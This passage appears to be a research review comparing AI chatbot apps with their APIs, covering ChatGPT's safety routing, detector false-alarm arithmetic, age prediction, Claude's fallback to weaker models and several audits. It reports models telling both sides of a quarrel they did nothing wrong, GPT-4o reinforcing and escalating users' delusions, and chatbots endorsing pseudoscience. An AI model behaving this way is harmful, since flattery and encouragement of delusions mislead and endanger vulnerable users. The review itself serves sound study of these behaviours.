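The most relevant results for GPT-4o users come from a clinician review reported in OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). Psychiatrists and psychologists compared answers in difficult conversations and found that the new GPT-5 gave fewer undesired answers than GPT-4o: 39% fewer for mental health, 52% fewer for self-harm and suicide, and 42% fewer for emotional reliance. The clinicians agreed with one another on 71% to 77% of judgements, so some of these were close. Still, routing made roughly this switch between models for GPT-4o users after 3 October, so the results support OpenAI's view that people in distress got better answers.

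The addendum has no scores for GPT-5 Thinking, so it doesn't show whether Instant had caught up with that model. It also has no scores for gpt-5-chat-safety or the detector.

### What ended in December 2025

OpenAI's note on the December rollback, which Devicebase reproduced, covered questions that ChatGPT flagged as ones where reasoning might help. That month, an OpenAI spokesperson told Wired that sensitive conversations would also no longer go to reasoning models.

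The December change removed a remaining way for free users' messages to reach a reasoning model without the user selecting one, but OpenAI's notes don't show that it ended safety routing. The December note applied only to the Free and Go plans. Since October, sensitive messages had been going to GPT-5 Instant when the user had selected Auto or a non-reasoning model. Neither the note nor the remark to Wired ruled out a switch between two fast models.

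For Plus and Pro users, the latest clear rule is still the one from September 2026. Under that rule, ChatGPT could switch models for safety reasons, but no longer because a request was difficult. OpenAI's help article does not name the model it would switch to.

The original complaint can no longer arise in the same form. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026 and later announced dates for removing GPT-4.5 and o3, so users have fewer older models to be moved from.

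OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes another way to handle these conversations. The company says it trained its models to recognize risk that builds up over time and introduced safety summaries, which are short notes about worrying content in earlier chats. A separate model writes the summaries, and ChatGPT keeps them for a limited time and uses them only when they bear on a serious safety concern. With these changes, GPT-5.5 Instant's performance in tests that spanned several conversations improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others, but OpenAI didn't give the underlying rates. The summaries scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so some presumably contained mistakes.

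This approach changes the model's input and can leave the model in place, so a user who hovers over a button to see the model's name would not detect the change. A researcher testing from a new account would not encounter a safety summary, because the account has no earlier chats to summarize.

### The arithmetic of detecting distress

Any detector for something rare will produce many false alarms. Suppose ChatGPT receives 1,000,000 messages, of which 2,000 show acute distress, and the detector catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest.

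| Message | Switched | Not switched | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shows acute distress | 1,800 | 200 | 2,000 |
| Does not | 9,980 | 988,020 | 998,000 |
| Total | 11,780 | 988,220 | 1,000,000 |

Only 1,800 of the 11,780 switched messages, about 15%, show distress. If *p* is the share of messages that show distress, *r* the share of those that the detector catches and *f* the false-alarm rate, then

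$$P(\text{distress} \mid \text{switched}) = \frac{p\,r}{p\,r + (1-p)\,f}$$

The real share of correct switches could well be lower. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.05% of messages contained signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, a quarter of the share in the example. At that rate, about 4% of the same detector's switches would be correct. For possible psychosis or mania, which OpenAI found in 0.01% of messages, under 1% would be correct. OpenAI acknowledged the problem in a footnote, where it compared its detection system to a test for a rare disease that flags more healthy people than sick ones.

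A better detector would help a great deal. In the original example, reducing the false alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% would leave 998 false alarms, and 64% of switches would be correct. But a stricter threshold usually also misses more people in distress, and the detector in the example already misses 200.

Routing can still be a good policy when few of its switches are correct. Suppose the user's chosen model answers 20% of the distressed messages badly and the replacement answers 10% badly, a reduction similar to the one clinicians found between GPT-4o and GPT-5. Switching then prevents 180 bad answers but includes 9,980 unnecessary switches, or about 55 for each bad answer prevented. If the replacement is nearly as good for ordinary purposes, preventing one harmful answer to someone considering suicide seems worth 55 slightly different replies.

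Switching users by mistake does more harm if the replacement model is worse at what they wanted, such as fiction or a particular conversational style. OpenAI's October results cover difficult conversations and do not show how users switched by mistake rated their answers. In 2026, the company did check whether safety summaries affected ordinary chats, and found no meaningful preference in internal tests between chats with and without them.

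False alarms would also affect some users more than others. At a rate of 1% per message, a person who sends 100 ordinary messages has a 63% chance of at least one mistaken switch, if the risk is independent for each message. Someone who writes warmly to a chatbot, or uses it to draft sad stories, would probably be switched more often than someone who only asks for spreadsheet formulas, who might never be switched at all. The adults who had chosen GPT-4o for its manner were probably among the most exposed to these mistakes.

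Switching models in response to affection may not be a false alarm, because the router might be designed to do so. In October 2025, OpenAI made emotional reliance on the chatbot one of its standard safety concerns and added a Model Spec section that discourages language likely to foster isolation or dependence. But OpenAI's definition of emotional reliance involves attachment that harms a person's relationships, well-being or obligations, and a compliment to "Nexus" is very weak evidence of that.

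Turley's appeal to the Model Spec answers part of the objection. If GPT-4o was more likely to break the Spec's rules on self-harm, letting it answer because the user preferred it would put the choice of model above the promised behaviour. Users choose a model partly for its style, and few would insist on keeping it in an emergency if it made more mistakes. The argument is weaker for the 9,980 other messages, where GPT-4o's answer might have followed the Spec too. OpenAI would also have to measure whether routing can make the whole product follow the Spec, which Turley stated only as a goal.

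These reasons don't justify switching models without telling the user. The second model's answer is what protects the user, and adding a line that names the model wouldn't change that answer. OpenAI might reasonably worry that someone in crisis would feel rejected by the notice, though neutral wording could reduce that risk. There is a fairly strong case for overriding an adult's choice of model in rare emergencies, but a weaker one for making users ask whether it has happened.

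### Treatment by predicted age

ChatGPT also adjusts its behaviour to the user's likely age. In September 2025, OpenAI wrote in *Building towards age prediction* that ChatGPT would default to the under-18 experience when it was unsure of someone's age. OpenAI began introducing age prediction on its consumer plans in January 2026.

According to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, as it stood in November 2026, the system uses signals such as the general topics a person discusses, the times of day they use ChatGPT and the age of the account. If it predicts that an eligible user may be under 18, ChatGPT turns on ChatGPT for Teens, even if the user gave an adult date of birth. This can limit some features and reduce graphic violence, sexual or romantic roleplay, risky viral challenges and content that promotes extreme dieting.

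Predicted age therefore changes the behaviour a user gets. OpenAI's article does not mention a different model, so the change may come from instructions, filters or both. The Model Spec has allowed for this change since December 2025, when OpenAI added principles for users aged 13 to 17. Under these principles, for example, the model should refuse sexualized or violent immersive roleplay and encourage teenagers at risk to involve a trusted adult.

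A mistaken age prediction lasts longer than a mistaken safety switch. An adult whom the system takes for a teenager gets the teen version in every conversation until the prediction changes or they verify their age with a selfie or an identity document. But OpenAI tells people by email and in the app when a new prediction moves their account to a different age category, and the settings show the current one. Researchers who test ChatGPT from new accounts should record that setting, because it could explain a difference they would otherwise attribute to the model.

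### When a dangerous request goes to a weaker model

In 2025, OpenAI switched distressed users to a model that it considered safer. Companies now also switch users to deliberately weaker models to prevent access to dangerous capabilities.

Anthropic provides the fullest descriptions. According to its *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, automated classifiers check every request to Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5. Requests that look like offensive hacking can move to the older Opus 4.8. On Opus 5.5, certain requests about biology or developing advanced language models go to Opus 5. Anthropic blocks attempts to extract the model's internal reasoning instead of switching models. Ordinary questions about symptoms, such as headaches, should stay with Opus 5.5.

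Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 have broader restrictions. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* advises against using them for professional biology research because so many legitimate requests would fall back to Opus. It also acknowledges false positives and describes the safeguards as "intentionally broad". According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, the company may similarly send programmers' cybersecurity requests to GPT-5.2 if its automated systems flag them, although it expects this to affect very little traffic.

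Anthropic shows users more than OpenAI did in 2025.

| | ChatGPT safety routing, autumn 2025 | Claude fallback, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Better answers to sensitive messages | Limiting misuse of advanced capabilities |
| Duration | One message at a time | Rest of the conversation, unless the user switches back |
| What the user sees | The model's name, if they ask or look for it | A notice, and a label on the answer |
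| Opt-out | None mentioned in Turley's statement | A setting that pauses the chat instead of switching |

Anthropic may have learned to make model switching visible from a controversy of its own. Tech Jack Solutions, a technology vendor summarizing press reports, wrote that Fable 5 launched on 9 June 2026 with safeguards that silently weakened some answers to developers. Two days later, by this account, Anthropic called that the wrong trade-off and replaced those safeguards with visible switching.

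Even a visible switch can be hard to predict, because Anthropic's classifiers check everything the model reads, including memory, files, web results and content from connected services. Two people can send Claude the same harmless question and get answers from different models because of material that neither of them typed. In the formula from the first section, the user's context therefore affects both which model answers and how it behaves.

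In the API, however, flagged requests are refused by default, and developers must set up any fallback themselves. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter, describes how this complicated independent tests of Fable 5. Artificial Analysis found that the fallback model, Opus 4.8, answered roughly 8% of the tasks in its main index, and it included those answers in Fable 5's score. It also lists Claude Opus 5.5 "with fallback", which means another model may have contributed to the result.

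The way refusals are scored can greatly change a model's result. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the evaluation company Vals AI gave Fable 5 a score of 93.18% when Opus 4.8 answered the refused questions, and 55.56% when refusals counted as failures. The first score is closer to what a user of Anthropic's app would receive, and the second to what a developer would get through the API without a fallback. Neither score measures Fable 5 alone on the full set of questions.

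## Tests that put the same prompts to the app and the API

Company documents and user reports show that ChatGPT can switch models, but not how much its answers differ from those a researcher gets through the API. Researchers have measured this by sending the same prompts to the app and the API, and they found differences in most of the products they tested. The API usually did better on short benchmark questions. For sycophancy and conversations about delusions, whether the app or the API did better depended on the model.

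### How the Stanford audit worked

At Stanford, Wang, Baumann and colleagues ran the largest of these tests. They compared seven systems with their API counterparts: GPT 5.3 Instant and GPT 5.4 Thinking in ChatGPT, Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, and Gemini 3 Flash in its Fast and Thinking modes. Between 6 March and 24 May 2026, they ran nine benchmarks through each system's app and API, repeating every question five times on each, and collected about 102,000 answers.

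The design removes several ordinary causes of differences between app and API answers. The researchers' software waited until every app and API session was ready, then submitted each question to all of them within seconds, so a model update between tests could not easily explain a difference. The researchers opened new accounts, turned off memory and chat history, and disabled tools except in Gemini, where they asked both the app and the API not to search the web. They then converted the app's answers to plain text and scored both sets with the same software. A reviewer checked 1,280 answers by hand, mostly ones the software had marked wrong, and agreed with the software 98.7% of the time.

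Memory and tools were off in this test, so it comes closest to the experience of a new subscriber who asks short questions. The ChatGPT accounts were on the Enterprise plan and the others on paid Pro plans, so the results may not hold for free users, who often get a different model.

### Lower average scores in the app

The scores below are averages over the seven systems.

| Benchmark | What it tests | API | App | Difference (points) |
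|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | Science exam questions | 99.0% | 98.6% | 0.4 |
| GSM8K | School mathematics problems | 98.7% | 97.0% | 1.7 |
| HellaSwag | Choosing a sensible continuation | 94.4% | 93.5% | 0.9 |
| MMLU | Academic subjects | 94.7% | 93.2% | 1.5 |
| TruthfulQA | Common misconceptions | 92.0% | 89.1% | 2.9 |
| WinoGrande | Filling a blank with the right one of two nouns | 93.8% | 88.5% | 5.3 |
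| BBQ | Reliance on social stereotypes | 93.3% | 91.1% | 2.2 |
| AA-Omniscience | Expert factual knowledge | 49.9% | 46.0% | 3.9 |
| AITA | Not siding with whoever is asking | 79.1% | 67.2% | 11.9 |

All seven systems did worse in the app than through the API, by between 1.9 points for Gemini 3 Flash Thinking and 4.6 for GPT 5.4 Thinking. The average gap was 3.4 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.2 to 5.6. The interval is wide because it accounts for the large variation in the gap between benchmarks. When Wang and colleagues treated the nine benchmarks as fixed and resampled only the questions, they estimated a gap of 3.2 points, with a much narrower interval from 2.8 to 3.6. The gap is therefore well established on these benchmarks, but its size on other kinds of questions is much less certain.

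The difference between the app and the API was statistically significant in 42 of the 63 combinations of system and benchmark, after a correction for the number of tests. The API was ahead in 40 of those 42. The app was ahead in the other two, both with GPT 5.3 Instant, on HellaSwag and BBQ. The AITA test raises the overall average gap considerably. Without it, the gap is about 2.3 points.

The apps were also less consistent. Two randomly chosen runs of the same question were either both right or both wrong 96.9% of the time in the API and 94.8% of the time in the app. The difference was around one percentage point for most systems, but 3.9 and 5.6 points for the two ChatGPT systems.

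The order of the systems also changed. For each benchmark, Wang and colleagues ranked the seven systems by API score and by app score, then calculated the correlation between the rankings, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. The average was 0.52. Part of the reordering is expected, because tiny differences can change the order of systems that score almost the same. The correlation was 0.11 on MMLU, where every system scored between about 92% and 96%, and 0.96 on AA-Omniscience, where scores ran from about 12% to 63%. API rankings therefore indicate large differences between apps fairly well but small ones poorly. Even a moderate lead can disappear, though. On WinoGrande, Claude Sonnet 4.6 beat the smaller Haiku 4.5 by 5.1 points through the API but lost to it by 0.7 points in the app.

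### More reassurance for people in the wrong

The difference was largest on AITA, a benchmark named after the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole", where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were at fault. Each item has two versions. The first is the original post, whose writer the forum's users judged not at fault. The second tells the same conflict from the other person's perspective, so the person asking is at fault.

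In an invented example, a woman tells the model that she refused to lend her car to a brother who has crashed it twice. In the reversed version, the brother describes the refusal and asks whether he was wrong to shout at her. If the model reassures both of them, it has sided with whoever was asking, and the test counts the pair as sycophantic. The score is the share of pairs in which the model does not do this.

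On average, the systems reassured both sides in about 21% of pairs through the API and 33% in the app. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed most, with its score falling from 72.6% through the API to 44.2% in the app, where it reassured both sides in more than half of pairs. Gemini 3 Flash Fast scored 19 points lower in the app. Only GPT 5.3 Instant scored higher there, by 3 points, but that difference was not statistically significant.

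The score is a flawed measure of sycophancy, because a model that blamed every poster would never reassure both sides and so would get 100%. The app's lower score shows that it more often told people they had done nothing wrong, which could come from either a gentler manner in general or a tendency to agree with the user. Either way, someone who wants an honest opinion about a quarrel is badly served.

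### Is the gap as large as a model upgrade?

Wang and colleagues conclude that moving from the API to the app can reduce performance as much as going back a full model version, but their own figures support this only weakly.

The claim is based on GPT 5.4 Thinking, which scored about 5 points higher on average through the API than through the app. For comparison, GPT 5.3 Instant and GPT 5.4 without reasoning, both run through the API, differed by an average of 4.5 points, ignoring the direction of each difference. GPT 5.4 without reasoning scored lower than GPT 5.3 Instant on eight of the nine benchmarks but 14.4 points higher on AITA. With direction counted, it scored 1.3 points lower on average.

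Much of GPT 5.4 Thinking's gap also comes from one benchmark, WinoGrande, where it answered 94.0% of questions correctly through the API and 75.0% in the app. On the other eight benchmarks, its gap averages about 3.3 points, less than the difference of about 4 points between the two versions. The comparison with an upgrade therefore depends heavily on WinoGrande, and it works for one system, which had the largest overall gap of the seven.

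### Attempts to make the API behave like the app

Wang and colleagues tested whether adding a system prompt or changing a setting would close the gap between the app and the API. If either worked, researchers could keep using the API with that adjustment.

For five of the systems, the researchers added circulating copies of the app's system prompt to their API requests. This made the API nearly as inconsistent as the app, with repeat agreement falling from 97.2% to 95.4%, compared with 94.8% in the app. It did not bring the accuracy scores closer, as the average size of the gap went from 6.5 points to 6.4 by the researchers' measure. A simple average of the 45 gaps they list is smaller, at 3.8 points before and 4.2 after, but also shows no narrowing.

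The averages hide large movements on individual benchmarks, and the AITA scores are the clearest example.

| System | API | API with copied system prompt | App |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.3 Instant | 67.6% | 56.5% | 70.6% |
| GPT 5.4 Thinking | 84.8% | 73.4% | 75.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 79.2% | 88.0% | 68.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77.0% | 75.9% | 66.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Fast | 85.8% | 55.9% | 66.8% |

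The copied system prompt lowered Gemini's score by 30 points, so a system prompt can change how readily a model sides with the user. The copy almost reproduced the app's score for GPT 5.4 Thinking, but it moved Opus's score away from the app's.

System prompts could still cause the gap, because a bad copy of the app's system prompt would fail to reproduce the app's behaviour even if the real one were entirely responsible. The copy for GPT 5.3 Instant is particularly doubtful because it lowered the model's HellaSwag score from 88.3% to 63.0%, while the app scored 91.3%.

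Changing the settings had less effect. Wang and colleagues varied temperature and a related sampling setting for four models on two benchmarks, and accuracy did not change significantly in any of the eight tests. Varying the amount of reasoning made a significant difference in one of eight tests, in which GPT 5.4's accuracy on HellaSwag varied by 2.2 points.

These experiments did not test the largest gaps between the app and the API. The researchers varied the settings only on BBQ and HellaSwag, where the four models' app and API scores differed by an average of 2.4 points, and not on AITA or WinoGrande. The biggest drop in the audit was Claude Haiku 4.5's 28 points on AITA, which no experiment tried to reproduce. The researchers also had no public copy of a system prompt for that model.

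Another possible explanation is that ChatGPT's "Thinking" option reasoned less than the API model or not at all. Other figures in the audit allow a rough check. Through the API with reasoning off, GPT 5.4 scored 85.4% on WinoGrande and 82.0% on AITA. The app scored lower, at 75.0% and 75.6%. On HellaSwag, the app was probably reasoning, because it scored 94.0%, while the API model scored 81.7% with reasoning off. Missing reasoning could explain part of the gap on some benchmarks, but not all of it.

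### What the audit found about routing

Some of the difference could come from the companies sending particular accounts or conversations to other models. Wang and colleagues looked for this using the 200 BBQ questions.

They first compared three accounts on the same plan for each of four systems. The Claude and Gemini accounts differed by at most 1.2 points. The three ChatGPT accounts scored 93.9%, 90.7% and 93.8%. These differences were not significant (p = 0.08), but their range of 3.2 points is larger than the 2.5-point difference between app and API for the same model and benchmark. Large differences between accounts are therefore unlikely, but the check does not rule out one as big as the difference between app and API.

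They also tested whether asking many benchmark questions in one session affected the answers. Starting a new chat for every question made almost no difference. GPT 5.3 Instant scored 93.7% instead of 93.9%, and Claude Haiku 83.1% instead of 84.0%. The researchers describe their main procedure inconsistently, stating in one place that every question got a new chat and in another that the BBQ questions ran one after another in a single session. The similar scores suggest that the choice between these procedures mattered little, at least on BBQ. The hour and the day of the week also explained almost none of the variation in correct answers.

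These findings make it less likely that a company gave some of the accounts a much worse model or changed models partway through a long session. They have little bearing on safety routing, because BBQ's short questions about stereotypes contain no signs of distress. An AITA post about a painful family argument might be more likely to trigger safety routing, but the researchers did not repeat these checks on AITA.

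### Long conversations about delusions

*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026), a Princeton study, compared GPT-4o and GPT-5 Instant in ChatGPT with the API models that OpenAI offered as their equivalents. The team tried 14 opening messages with each model in both the app and the API, which produced 56 conversations of 20 turns each. Some openings suggested mania or psychosis. In one, the user had slept two hours and thought that the lifts in the building were responding to them. Other openings concerned conspiracy theories, pseudoscience or AI consciousness.

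Another language model, Kimi K2, played the user. The researchers instructed it to be trusting and to let the chatbot lead it into delusional thinking, but not to introduce such thinking itself. For the app tests, research assistants copied each message into ChatGPT by hand, using new Plus accounts and temporary chats. Two assistants graded every reply for four negative and four positive behaviours, and rated the strength of each instance from 1 to 3. Because a reply could contain several instances, the average score per turn can exceed 3.

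| Average strength per turn | GPT-4o, API | GPT-4o, app | GPT-5, API | GPT-5, app |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All negative behaviours | 12.70 | 7.40 | 1.95 | 2.26 |
| Reinforcing delusions | 6.59 | 3.57 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| Escalating the emotion or story | 3.01 | 1.73 | 0.11 | 0.28 |
| Sycophancy | 1.98 | 1.66 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| All positive behaviours | 0.29 | 2.39 | 5.05 | 3.22 |
| Referring the user to help | 0.02 | 0.81 | 1.50 | 0.85 |
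| Pushing back | 0.06 | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.44 |

GPT-4o behaved much worse through the API than in the app, reinforcing delusions almost twice as strongly and hardly ever suggesting outside help. A researcher who had used only the API would have overestimated both the danger to ChatGPT users and the improvement from GPT-4o to GPT-5. Negative behaviours fell by about 85% through the API and 70% in the app.

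GPT-5 was slightly worse in the app, but with 14 conversations in each setting, the difference could easily be due to chance. Its sycophancy score was practically the same in both. GPT-4o's was also fairly similar, although the graders agreed poorly on what counted as sycophancy. In the Stanford audit, by contrast, the gap was largest for sycophancy. However, the Princeton graders looked for open praise or flattery, while the Stanford audit used AITA, which tests whether a model will tell people that they were wrong.

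GPT-4o referred users to help 40 times as often in the app as through the API. The ratio is so large mainly because the API figure is close to zero, and a few more referrals there would have reduced it sharply. The app figure is also uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 0.1 to 1.5. It is safer to conclude that referrals were almost absent in the API and fairly common in the app. The graders agreed more on referrals than on any other behaviour, which makes this result more trustworthy than most of the others.

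After the first turn, the app and the API no longer received exactly the same prompts, because the simulated user responded to whatever the chatbot had just written. A cautious early reply could make the conversation calmer, and an encouraging one could make it wilder. This is closer to real use than a list of fixed questions, but a small initial difference can grow over 20 turns. For GPT-4o's reinforcement of delusions and its escalation, the difference shrank instead. Both began higher in the API, but the app had caught up after about 15 turns. Many people who get into trouble with chatbots talk to them for far longer than that, so the app's early advantage may protect them less than the averages suggest.

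### Could safety routing explain the referrals to help?

One possible explanation for the referrals is that another model wrote some of them. OpenAI's safety routing, which it began testing in September 2025, could pass individual GPT-4o messages to a GPT-5 model. Kirgis and colleagues note that nothing indicates the router was active in the API. They date their API tests to early October but give no date for the app tests. If the assistants ran the GPT-4o conversations in the app after routing began, some of the replies graded as GPT-4o's could have come from a different model. The evidence for this explanation is mixed.

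GPT-4o in the app did best on the openings that suggested mania or psychosis. Positive behaviours outweighed negative ones in three of those five conversations and in none of the five about conspiracies. A distress detector would produce this pattern. The research assistants also noticed abrupt changes. One wrote that GPT-4o recommended professional help in the early turns, then began to escalate rapidly after about turn 7. Another said that a GPT-4o conversation in the app "seemed more like the behavior of gpt 5 than 4o".

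The timing fits the routing hypothesis less well. GPT-4o's referrals peaked at the fourth turn and then declined, while its reinforcement of delusions grew. A detector that judged each message separately should have reacted more often as the conversations became stranger. GPT-5 in the app also differed from GPT-4o's early replies, since it made few referrals at first and more towards the end. The app's system prompt might explain the decline better, if it contained advice about people in crisis that influenced GPT-4o less as the conversation grew longer. The assistants could have tested the routing hypothesis by recording which model name ChatGPT showed for each reply, but Kirgis and colleagues report no such record.

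### One model name, two months apart

Kirgis and colleagues also compared their API results with earlier ones from SpiralBench, the benchmark that supplied their opening messages. SpiralBench had tested the same API names in mid-August 2025, shortly after GPT-5 launched. On the same 14 openings, GPT-5 showed about ten times as much negative behaviour as positive behaviour in August. By early October, positive behaviour outweighed negative behaviour by a similar margin. GPT-5 graded both sets of conversations, so these figures are not directly comparable with the human grades above.

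GPT-4o's API results hardly changed over the same two months. That is good evidence that the GPT-5 model had changed, because a change in the simulated user or the grading would probably have affected GPT-4o too.

Kirgis and colleagues present this as a change in a model whose name and version had stayed the same. But OpenAI described the API name, gpt-5-chat-latest, as pointing to whichever GPT-5 snapshot ChatGPT was using at the time, which implied that the model could change. An obvious possible cause is OpenAI's 3 October update of GPT-5 Instant, which greatly improved the model's results in the company's own test on delusions, psychosis and mania. If OpenAI moved the API name to the new version immediately and the Princeton tests came after that, the update could explain most of the reversal.

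The same update might explain why GPT-5 did slightly better through the API than in the app. If the assistants ran the app conversations in September and the API conversations after 3 October, they compared an older model with a newer one. The Stanford team avoided this problem by submitting each question to the app and the API at almost the same time.

An app can also change while the API stays the same. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026), a study of how chatbots respond to pseudoscience, includes repeated tests of Grok 4.1 Fast. Higher scores mean more support for a pseudoscientific claim. In November 2025, the model scored 74.8 through the API and 71.7 on the web. In another round, the API score was still about 75, but most web answers scored zero.

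### Differences in both directions

Smaller comparisons confirm that neither the app nor the API is always better behaved. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) covers four models, three of which were more sycophantic in the app. The fourth, DeepSeek, was more sycophantic through the API and had the largest difference. The table lists this result with examples from the other studies.

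| Behaviour measured | Model | API | App | Worse in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reassuring both sides of a conflict (Wang and colleagues) | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 27.4% | 55.8% | App |
| Moral sycophancy (*Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*) | DeepSeek | 82.3% | 43.0% | API |
| Negative behaviours per turn (Kirgis and colleagues) | GPT-4o | 12.70 | 7.40 | API |
| Support for a pseudoscientific claim (*Opaque Epistemic Mediation*) | GPT-4.1 | 34.7 | 12.6 | API |
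| Support for a pseudoscientific claim (*Opaque Epistemic Mediation*) | Gemini 3 Pro | 15.0 | 35.7 | App |

The direction of the difference between app and API results varies, so a researcher can't correct API results by adding or subtracting a standard amount. For example, the 3.4-point average from Stanford wouldn't help predict how DeepSeek's app handles a moral question.

Content moderation may follow a more regular pattern. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* cites earlier evidence that the GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash apps moderated sensitive prompts, such as those involving hate speech, more strongly than their APIs. Wang and colleagues also cite an audit of such differences, *Dual Standards* by Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues (2026). An app can be stricter about hate speech and still be more flattering, so a good result on one behaviour doesn't justify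 assuming anything about the other.

The weakest evidence comes from personality questionnaires. In *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?*, Fedorinina, Fattakhova and colleagues (2026) compared seven models and found that their answers were less hostile through the API than in the app. This surprised the researchers, because stronger safety restrictions in the app might have produced the opposite. But 15 Russian-speaking volunteers had collected the app answers from chatbots with memory functions, which they had been using for more than six months. The API prompt also differed from the app prompt, asking for the first answer that came to mind rather than an accurate one. Some of the model names also do not match. The difference in hostility could therefore come from the users' histories, the wording or the models.

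### Why a gap does not identify its cause

Apps that work very differently can show the same gap from the API. In an invented example, a model gives a good answer 80% of the time through the API, and the app does so 70% of the time. The app's system prompt might make the same model slightly worse at everything. Or the app might send 80% of messages to that model, which still does well on 80% of them, and the rest to a weaker model that does well on 30%. The total is again 70% (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3), but most messages get the same quality as in the API, while a minority get much worse answers. Outsiders also can't rule out that the app runs a different checkpoint under the same name, in which case the gap would be a difference between two models.

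Variation between runs can sometimes narrow the possibilities. GPT 5.4 Thinking's 19-point gap on WinoGrande had a standard error of 4.9 points across five runs, which means that the gap in a single run typically varied by about 11 points. If the app had answered each of the 133 questions independently with a 75% chance of success, the standard deviation of its score between runs would have been only

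$$\sqrt{\frac{0.75 \times 0.25}{133}} \approx 0.038$$

or 3.8 points. Random variation in the API's answers would add little to this. Some whole runs therefore seem to have gone much worse than others. A fixed system prompt would not explain that, but a change of model, account group or reasoning setting between runs could.

An outdated API model is a less likely explanation. Wang and colleagues ran this test on 8 March 2026, three days after the date in the API model's name, so OpenAI had little time to update the app's version. Their account check can't show which explanation is right either, because for ChatGPT it covered only GPT 5.3 Instant on BBQ.

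## Search, health features and connected accounts in the app

Most of the paired tests in the previous section ran with tools switched off. In everyday use, web search and connected accounts add material to the model's input, so two people using the same model can get answers based on different facts.

### How a search changes an answer

The product decides whether to search the web, writes a query, and receives pages or extracts from them. The model then writes its answer from that material. Developers can also turn on web search in OpenAI's API, but any of these steps may work differently there.

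How often a chatbot searches can greatly affect its accuracy, even when the search results are identical. Suppose a model answers questions about a medicine that its maker recalled this week, and is correct 90% of the time if it searches and 20% of the time if it doesn't. In an app that searches for 80% of such questions, it gets 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 76%, right. Through an API tool that searches for only 40% of them, it gets 48% right.

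In *Understanding ChatGPT Citations*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) observed the later steps by recording the data that ChatGPT's servers sent to the browser. They asked GPT-5.3 Instant and GPT-5.5 Instant the same 80 questions, half in English and half in Chinese, 20 times each. They tested two other models on about 30 questions each, so those results are less comparable.

| Model in ChatGPT | Queries per answer | Main pages retrieved | Pages cited |
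|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 2.4 | 39.4 | 5.9 |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 1.1 | 18.7 | 5.6 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 11.8 | 73.5 | 7.8 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | 1.5 | 23.5 | 6.5 |

In the runs where the queries were visible, GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.5 never searched for the user's exact words. When the question was in Chinese, they searched only in English in about two-thirds of runs, whereas GPT-5.2 had almost always searched in both languages. Changing the model could therefore change which country's websites informed an answer, even if the search engine stayed the same. GPT-5.4 Thinking usually searched in several rounds and narrowed its later queries, often to a single website.

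ChatGPT did not cite most of the pages it retrieved. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* similarly notes that a list of citations is an incomplete record of what a search returned, and that companies expose different parts of those results. A page the user never sees may still have influenced the answer.

Search does not always improve a chatbot's answers. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.3 Instant on 401 multiple-choice questions about social bias and safety, in the app and through the API, with search on and off.

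| Correct answers | API, search off | App, search off | API, search on | App, search on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ (social bias) | 81.9% | 79.1% | 77.8% | 75.9% |
| SafetyBench (safety knowledge) | 88.5% | 85.9% | 80.6% | 84.4% |

Accuracy fell in all four comparisons when search was on. On SafetyBench, the app was less accurate than the API with search off but more accurate with search on, because the API's accuracy fell much further. Testing only with search off would therefore have given the wrong ranking for people who use search. However, the test questions rarely need information from the web, so the results don't show that search makes answers about recent events worse.

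### Fifty questions from patients

In *Challenges of Auditing* (2026), Pu, Chang and colleagues at Duke University compared answers to 50 questions that patients had posted on a medical website. In April 2026 they submitted each question three times to GPT-5.3 Instant and three times to GPT-5.4 Thinking, in both ChatGPT and the API. The GPT-5.4 tests used web search. In August they added ChatGPT Health, a health feature in the app, using GPT-5.3 with no connected records.

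| Average | GPT-5.3, API | GPT-5.3, app | GPT-5.3, Health | GPT-5.4, API | GPT-5.4, app |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length in words | 268 | 377 | 373 | 425 | 451 |
| Reading level (US school grade) | 8.9 | 8.0 | 7.4 | 10.9 | 11.8 |
| List items per 100 words | 4.1 | 6.4 | 6.6 | 1.7 | 0.4 |
| Answers with emoji | 0.7% | 36.7% | 28.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Answers that ask the user for more information | 54.0% | 76.0% | 91.3% | 76.7% | 52.0% |
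| Answers that state a limit ("I can't") | 10.0% | 6.0% | 0.8% | 42.0% | 24.7% |

With GPT-5.3, the app gave longer and simpler answers than the API, used more lists and asked more follow-up questions. With GPT-5.4, the app's answers were harder to read than the API's, had fewer lists and asked for more information much less often. They were still longer, but only because ChatGPT displayed a short preamble about its approach. Without the preamble, the app's answers averaged 380 words, 45 fewer than the API's.

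The app's hidden system prompt could explain the reversal, for example if OpenAI used it to tell GPT-5.4 to ask fewer questions. The Duke team could not check this.

The medical content differed much less. Pu and colleagues listed the conditions, tests, treatments and referrals that each answer added to the patient's question. Two GPT-5.4 answers shared 61.9% of these items on average when they came from the same access mode, and 58.6% when one came from the app and the other from the API. The levels of care that the answers named, from self-care to calling 911, did not differ significantly between the app and the API for either model.

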